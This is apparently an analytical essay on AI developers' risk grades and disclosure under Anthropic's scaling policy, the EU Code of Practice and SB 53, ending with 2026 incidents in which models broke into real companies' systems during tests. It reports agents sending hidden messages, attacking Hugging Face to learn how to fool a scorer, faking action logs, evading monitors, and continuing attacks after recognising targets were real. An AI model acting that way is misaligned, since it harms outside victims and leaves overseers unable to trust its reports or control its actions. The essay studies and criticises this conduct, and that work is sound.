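Results in the September card cast some doubt on the claim. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat Mythos Preview on tests of covert ability, including LinuxArena, where a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. It succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15 per cent in both settings, but against an older and weaker monitor. Because the monitor had improved along with the model, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its current oversight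 than Mythos Preview had been at release, and that the claim was not significantly weaker.

The comparison is reasonable for judging how well Anthropic can oversee its own models today, but it also makes the claim hard to disprove. A model can become steadily better at hiding, and the claim will still hold as long as a newer model monitors it. When it explained the update, Anthropic did not name a success rate at which it would drop the claim.

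### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its past tests on 23 July, according to the congressional letter. The next day it published the Opus 5 card, which graded the risk "very low" by comparison with Fable 5. thezvi's commentary on the card, *Claude Opus 5*, gives the full wording as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the review later found had been involved in one of the break-ins. Anthropic probably did not know this when it published the card, but it knew the review was under way.

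The risk report followed on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the changed grade and a powerful internal model that the company did not intend to release. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, but said its arguments probably still supported the milder grade. thezvi strongly disagreed, calling "very low" a misleading claim at best and leaning towards "medium".

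### What the policy attaches to a grade

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

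Anthropic argued that one company cannot deliver some safeguards alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, which the company publishes as goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It added that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

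Critics reply that a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. thezvi wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because "that is what commitments are for". He accepts that a company may relax its rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so while a decision is pending. In February, his *Claude Opus 4.6* had supported that model's release but warned that Anthropic's process for judging such releases was breaking down. GovAI's argument is strongest if Anthropic would have broken its pledge anyway, but nobody can now find out whether it would have.

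The consequences that remain depend mainly on what a model can do. Anthropic treats recent models as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applies automatic filters to the models' output, controls who may bypass the filters and guards the model weights against theft. The policy also lists four protective measures that the company plans to finish by the time a model could double the pace of AI research, including far more complete logging of the company's AI development.

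The misalignment grade is the result of the process and does not trigger another one. Neither the summary nor the alignment risk section of the September card links the change of wording to a new safeguard, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. "Low" is the level Anthropic aims for. In the same card, it describes applying the mitigations needed "to keep the risks low" when a model passes a threshold. It also grades the risks from automated research and from known chemical and biological weapons as "low". Moving misalignment to "low" gave it the same grade as those risks and did not cross a boundary.

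Whatever the grade, the policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and to explain in each system card whether the new model changes the latest report. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April. By thezvi's account, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

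METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review, shows how Anthropic reached a different "very low" grade in the February risk report, for the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic based that grade mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

### Does a grade with no consequences tell readers more?

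When a serious finding could force a pause, companies had a strong financial reason to avoid making one. They could soften the grade or reinterpret the threshold, as OpenAI did when it read a condition about autonomy into its own safeguards. Removing the threat of a pause removes much of that incentive. Anthropic can now grade a risk "medium" without stopping work, so it should find that grade easier to publish.

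But the burden of having to pause at "high" also gave people a reason to believe a grade of "low". Such a grade would have carried a little of the force of the carmaker's promise to pay for breakdowns, provided that someone else could check it. When a grade binds the company to nothing, the company can as easily give a low one to an unsafe model as to a safe one. The grade's credibility then depends on the published argument for it and the company's reputation.

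If the pledge had been discouraging Anthropic from assigning higher risk grades, such grades might have appeared soon after 24 February. Anthropic instead kept "very low" for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and raised the grade only after the break-ins. This is a weak test of the pledge's effect, because neither "very low" nor "low" would have come close to triggering a pause under the old policy. A model that deserved "medium" or "high" would be a better test.

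### How much the change proves

The August grade shows that Anthropic does not always understate its findings. It had an argument for "very low" that it still thought was probably sound, but it chose a higher grade, so by its own account it erred slightly towards overstatement. It also disclosed much that nobody had required it to, including gaps in its monitoring. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, came away with a moderately better opinion of the company.

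Still, changing the grade did Anthropic little harm. It had disclosed the break-ins two weeks earlier, so keeping the grade at "very low" would have looked careless. It might also have invited a complaint under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Anthropic also said the old grade was probably still justified, so readers who preferred that grade could keep it.

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this evidence is. Suppose that after such publicity a candid company would raise its grade 90 per cent of the time, and a company that habitually shades its grades would do so 60 per cent of the time. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that Anthropic is candid at 60 per cent. Suppose instead that the company had raised the grade before any outsider knew of the break-ins, which a candid company might do 30 per cent of the time and one that shades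 its grades 3 per cent of the time. The same reader should then put the chance at about 91 per cent.

Anthropic made another revision in the August report that may matter more, retroactively raising one of its February risk grades from "very low" to "low". thezvi reads this as a sign of further errors in the misalignment grade, but the passage he cites seems to come from the part on chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from The Next Web, covers another disclosure in the same report, that the company had left those filters off for its contractors' conversations for eleven months. By changing the February grade, Anthropic admitted that the one it had published was too mild. Whether that grade was an understatement or an honest mistake depends on what its writers knew about the filters at the time.

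## The EU Code of Practice: a detailed report to the regulator and a shorter one to the public

Anthropic publishes its risk grades and decides how much of its reasoning to include. In the European Union, Anthropic and several competitors have also agreed to justify their risk judgements to a regulator, confidentially and in more detail. They did so by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

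### What the law requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are the most advanced ones, whose failures could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The article, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models against theft and attack.

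These duties are short and general. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten detailed commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties (*Article 55*).

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on misalignment, and Meta said it would not sign at all.

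The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that regulators still depended on developers to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered them access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic they still had no access to Mythos.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a provider that refuses. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the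 software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This later deadline covers Claude Opus 4, the model in the blackmail test, which was released in May 2025.

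The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. Unlike SB 53's ban on misleading statements, this provision expressly covers omissions, but it applies only to what a company tells the Commission.

### What a signatory tells the AI Office about misalignment

Every signatory must assess four risks for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, even if the signatory considers them unimportant. One of the four is loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. The Code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which includes lying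 to users as well as to the developer.

A signatory first writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each of the four risks, the framework must set measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. A developer may use another test instead of tiers only for risks outside the four.

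OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, another of the four risks, so judged by that document alone, OpenAI falls short of the Code. But the Code requires only a summary for the public, and OpenAI may have sent the AI Office a fuller version that contains the missing tiers.

The second document is the Model Report, which is normally due by the time a model goes on the EU market. It must contain:

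- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the developer decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- all test results relevant to the risks, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

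Under the second item, if Anthropic relies on its claim about covert capabilities in a Model Report, it must tell the AI Office what would undermine that claim, which its September card did not specify. The Code does not require this condition to be a number, and it allows developers to express risk in words such as "moderate", so a signatory could still write "very low" without saying how low that is.

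Random samples make it harder for a developer to select favourable evidence, as the salesman does in Milgrom's model, but five samples reliably reveal only common behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 84 per cent of runs, as Opus 4 did in the blackmail test, five samples will almost certainly include a case. At a rate of 10 per cent, the chance is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5), and at 1 per cent it is about 5 per cent. The AI Office would need about 300 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of catching behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs. It can ask for more than five, but only if it already suspects something. The developer must also supply any other transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, but it decides which transcripts meet that test.

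A developer must normally have independent outsiders test the model too. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and the testers must receive adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may go without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. After release, it must give other independent evaluators free access and may not normally delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

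Developers can skip some of this for a model that is similar to an earlier one and no more dangerous. Anthropic reasoned this way when it graded Opus 5 by comparison with Fable 5. If the earlier model turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months under the Code to find another basis for comparison or assess the later model in full.

### What the public gets

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. The Code does not list the justification among the summary's required contents.

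| Subject | EU: report to the AI Office | EU: public summary | SB 53: public report by a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | all relevant results, with random samples | high-level description | summary |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | detailed justification | not specified | not required |
| What would overturn those reasons | required | not specified | not required |
| Outside evaluation | available reports, or an explanation for having none | not specified | how far outsiders took part |
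| Removals | only where national security law requires them | safety and commercial reasons | trade secrets, security and public safety, with a description where possible |

The EU duty to give reasons goes further than the one California's legislature cut from SB 53, because developers must also say what would prove them wrong. However, they give that answer to officials.

The justification has a built-in bias, because a signatory may release a model only after judging its risks acceptable. Every Model Report for a released model will therefore contain an argument that they are. A developer that judged them unacceptable would have to add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market. Officials at the AI Office can still check each step of the argument and see what it depends on, which a bare grade would not allow.

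Checking the arguments takes skilled staff. When the Code came out, the experts who had led work on the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In November 2026 several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised the same concern in a letter to EU leaders. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about things such as test results.

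### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and noted that a request does not prove a breach.

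Later that month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the two companies had received requests about break-ins by their models. The AI Office had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

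The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had raised this in their September system cards, so some of what they published was already shaping the regulator's questions. The Commission has not announced any fine or finding of a breach.

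### When an incident is serious

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm. The deadline is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within | In the Act's own definition? |
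|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | no |
| Death | 10 days | yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | yes |

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, must add a root cause analysis that includes the model's relevant outputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

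Under the Code, a signatory has to report what happened and what harm followed. This involves less judgement about risk than deciding whether a deception is reportable under SB 53, and it is easier to check. The Code also states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this with its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

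The drawback is that a model's deception does not count as a serious incident until it has contributed to one of the listed harms. The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, its term for events that could have become serious incidents but did not.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI told the EU authorities about its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, but California officials said the event fell below their state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, writing with Hannes Bastians, argues that the EU's reporting duty applied to this incident but may not apply to future ones.

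The wording of the Act and the Code supports the first half of the argument, but not conclusively. OpenAI has signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among serious breaches. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' part on 21 July. If it first learned of their involvement that day, its first report would have been due by 26 July.

The Act's own definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, does not mention cybersecurity. A break-in therefore counts only if it leads to one of the harms the definition does list, such as serious harm to property, and the Act does not specify whether compromised servers qualify. The Code cannot settle this, because under its own terms the Act's definitions prevail. OpenAI's decision to notify the authorities doesn't settle it either, since a cautious company might report an event without being sure it had to.

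The second half of the argument is stronger, because small changes to the facts could mean that a developer didn't have to report a similar attack. The first change is to the model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in June, so at least one of the models was probably on the EU market. But the Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. If the agents had used only the unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the attack.

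A regulator could reply that the Code refers to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. A developer also cannot always avoid the Act by keeping a model in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that when a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as being on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. An unreleased model that staff use every day as a programming assistant might therefore be covered, but a model that exists only in a test environment, where the break-ins happened, probably is not.

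The second change concerns harm. An agent that broke into a company's server, read a few files and left might not have caused serious harm to property or anyone's health. Under the Code's list, a report would seem to be due within five days, but a lawyer relying on the Act's definition would advise that it was not required. A non-signatory such as Meta could more easily argue that no report was due, because it never accepted the Code's list.

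The Commission's question about where the incidents affected the EU suggests that location may also matter. If the victim were an American hospital with no European customers, a provider could argue that the harm was unrelated to the EU market.

Even where the duty to report clearly applies, a company can report only what it has noticed. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and disclosed it five days before OpenAI did. Anthropic learned of break-ins by its models only when it searched its records that summer, so no deadline could have started before then.

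Another part of the Code closes some of these gaps by requiring a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. One example in the Code is a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model". A harmless break-in by an unreleased model could therefore require an update to the report on a released one. Since the definition of a similar model is not limited to the developer's own products, OpenAI's incident might oblige Anthropic to reconsider its reports. This route is slower than an incident report, because the developer only has to finish the update in a reasonable time and share it within five business days of approving it. The update also depends on the developer's own view of whether its reasoning still holds.

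Another problem, according to GovAI, is that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident. The developer therefore writes the root-cause analysis of its own model's behaviour. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events, while governments press for change.

### Writing for two audiences

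Some of the pressures towards mild wording weaken when only a regulator reads the report. Customers and journalists will not see a Model Report, so a serious finding in it produces no headlines like those about Opus 4 and blackmail. Article 78 of the Act also requires officials to keep trade secrets and other information confidential. A company that leaves out such a finding could face a large fine if the Commission later asks about the subject and the company gives an incomplete answer.

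In the worked example at the start, a grave public report cost the developer 40, mostly in lost business. If an equally grave confidential report of the same finding cost only 10, and a mild one still risked a penalty, the developer would have little reason to choose the mild one.

However, the regulator can restrict a model's release or order its withdrawal, and a developer that fears this has a reason to make its case for release look strong. The officials' duty of confidentiality also doesn't bind courts in other countries, so an American plaintiff or attorney general might try to obtain the developer's own copy of the report. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore write even its confidential reports with a court in mind.

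The arrangement also allows the two versions to differ. Suppose a model switched off a monitoring log in 6 of 200 tests. In its Model Report, the developer rates the risk of loss of control as moderate. It accepts the risk because a second monitor caught all six cases, and says this reasoning would fail if that monitor missed more than one case in ten. In its public summary, the developer writes: "We assessed the risk of loss of control and judged it acceptable with our safeguards in place."

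That sentence is accurate and arguably satisfies the Code, but it leaves out the grade and the weak point in the argument. If the second monitor later misses two cases in ten, the developer has to update its report to the AI Office. If it also publishes a new summary, that summary could repeat the same sentence, as long as the developer has found another reason to accept the risk.

The AI Office could notice the difference, since it would have both versions. But the safety chapter does not require the public summary to repeat the grade or the reasons in the confidential report, and the Act's fines for misleading information apply to replies to the Commission. Other EU laws, such as those on misleading advertising, might cover a deceptive summary. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might too, but California receives only its own confidential summaries, not the European report, which would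 often be the best evidence that a statement misled the public.

Insiders are another check. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for people professionally connected to a model provider. According to Help Net Security, these include contractors, whom SB 53's protections leave out. Members of the public can't use the AI Office's general complaints tool for complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Only companies that build products on a model have a separate channel for those. Outside evaluators can also publish findings that differ from the developer's summary.

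Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can say whether confidentiality has made developers franker, because the reports are not public. The public does not know whether OpenAI gave Astra a tier for loss of control in its Model Report, whether Anthropic gave the AI Office a graver assessment than the "low" in its September card, or what conditions either company named for abandoning its reasoning. It also does not know how many serious incidents developers have reported, or whether they met the deadlines. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the break-ins insufficient, but this does not show whether the companies played anything down, since a candid company could also leave questions unanswered.

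## How four developers described break-ins by their models in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each publicly acknowledged that one of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. The public can read these accounts, but not what OpenAI and Anthropic told the EU about the break-ins. The break-ins by Anthropic, Meta and Google models involved the same fault in tests by the same outside firm, yet the three companies described them quite differently.

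### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been impossible.

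About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood Research. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on the company's servers, collected passwords and copied some private data. Most already had the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had found those answers, and they wanted to learn how it worked so that they could fool it.

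Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and announced this on 21 July.

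### Who disclosed, and why

| Developer | Break-in (2026) | Public disclosure | What prompted it | Stated cause | Stated significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 21 July | the victim's announcement and an internal alert | agents cheating on a test, with reduced safeguards | "unprecedented", later a "warning shot" |
| Anthropic | from April; a later search found one in January | 30 July | its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure | a misunderstanding with Irregular that left internet access open | closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure |
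| Meta | by late July, exact date not given | 5 August | a press report | a misconfiguration by Irregular | similar to cases at other companies |
| Google | May | 18 September | a newspaper report | the model took real companies for part of the test | no need to disclose; the model "acted appropriately" |

OpenAI announced its role within a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence and would probably soon have traced the attack to the company anyway.

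Anthropic was under less pressure to disclose its three incidents because the two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. It identified the incidents on 24 July and published them six days later. Irregular, the testing firm, told the other affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta confirmed its case only after The Information, a technology news site, had reported it. Google confirmed its case after a Wall Street Journal report, at least seven weeks after hearing from Irregular.

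These disclosures spread partly as the economic theory of unravelling predicts, in which firms disclose because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, but Meta and Google knew of break-ins and said nothing. Customers had no reason to be suspicious of their silence because they didn't know there was anything to disclose, so the pressure had to come from journalists instead.

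### One fault, three descriptions

In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company described how each model behaved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks read 2026.
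- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It argued mainly that the testers had told the models they had no internet access, so the models arguably had reason to think that everything they found was simulated. This argument fits the research model reasonably well, but not Opus 4.7.

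Anthropic also overstated its evidence on that point. It reported that the model had rationalised the real company as part of the exercise in two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, and did not report what the model was thinking in the other two. But in its analysis, it gave this rationalisation as the reason for carrying on in every run where a model knew that the system was real. This small slip made the mild reading look better supported than it was. By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming two alignment problems.

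Meta published far less. It said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta acknowledged that the model had then exploited a security vulnerability, but described this as similar to what had happened at other companies. The comparison told readers little, because the earlier cases differed from one another. OpenAI's agents had found their own way onto the internet, whereas configuration errors had given the others access (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The radio reporter Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

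An unnamed source told The Information something Meta had not said, that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the victim's internal systems. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta launched its first coding agent on the day it confirmed the break-in, so it had a commercial reason to say little. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, thought the incidents had eroded trust in such models and would make security more important to the companies choosing between them.

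Of the four developers, Google gave the mildest assessment of its model's break-ins. Gemini had got into one company's network by guessing passwords, and in the other two cases it had used login details found in public files. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports, Google said that the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised its mistake. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that "the model acted appropriately".

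If Gemini did stop each time, it behaved better than Opus 4.7 and did what Anthropic says it most wants to see. But Adkins's phrase describes the model's stopping much better than the password-guessing that came before. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company offering a bounty invites the attempts, and nothing suggests that the three victims had done so.

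Google told the victims and the US authorities about the break-ins but did not tell the public, because it judged the event to be minor. The public could not dispute that judgement until the Wall Street Journal reported the facts. Google declined to name the victims or the version of Gemini involved, which makes its account hard to check.

### From "unprecedented" to "warning shot"

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title did not mention that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, but the text did. In it, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. It did not call their behaviour misaligned, though it did so in August. On 24 July, as AI executives demanded more detail, a spokesperson again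 called the incident unprecedented, Fortune (2026) reported.

"Unprecedented" concedes that an event is serious, but it also suggests that nobody could have seen it coming. OpenAI had grounds for the word, since its technical report, published on 26 August, describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. But Claude models had been breaking into real systems since January and Gemini had done so in May, although the public did not yet know. OpenAI's own staff had also seen warning signs, which OpenAI sets out in the report:

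- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the same kind of message board, and the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software hosting the board. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face attack began.

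Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's July account also gave a flattering impression of how it had detected the attack. Straight after describing the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, the alert on 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only the next day. The July account did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side, and it described OpenAI's findings as preliminary. OpenAI had known of its role for only a day.

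Alongside the technical report, OpenAI published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" for OpenAI "and for the world". In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot usually means an accident bad enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from. OpenAI warned that models with today's abilities could cause "loss-of-control incidents".

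The phrase also implies that the lesson applies to other developers. OpenAI predicted that their models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. That is probably true, but it puts OpenAI among those being warned, even though its own agents carried out the break-in.

Still, the grade does not look exaggerated. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI had paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. It probably would not have done so if it had privately thought the incident trivial.

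The technical report is milder than the blog post in places. In it, OpenAI attributes the misbehaviour to an "outlier scenario" and "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI's review also showed that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during part of the training.

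OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in its blog post that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of fault. "Could" is the safer word in a lawsuit, and OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response to the incident, but nothing public shows who chose either word.

OpenAI also argued that its products are safer than the models in the test. In an evaluation it created after the attack, adding its production software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems by more than a factor of 100. The technical report describes some of these experiments as preliminary. The results may reassure customers, but they are much less informative about the risk inside OpenAI, which tests its most capable models with safeguards removed.

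### The outside review

METR and Redwood published their joint review themselves, on the same day as OpenAI's documents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the review covered, could remove any non-public information, and limited the reviewers to thirty raw excerpts from the models' reasoning. The review did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. At OpenAI's request, it did cover whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

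METR disclosed in a footnote that its reviewers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. So a developer's concern for its reputation can also affect what its reviewers write, even when it doesn't pay them.

The review was nevertheless harsher about tampering than OpenAI's report was. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to falsify records of the agents' actions had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found that agents had faked some of those records in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, though all the cases were small tests. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received. The discrepancy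 matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing another attack relies heavily on monitoring.

METR also found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the agents' exact instructions. This makes it harder for readers to judge how far the agents disobeyed.

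### "Rogue model" and "containment failure"

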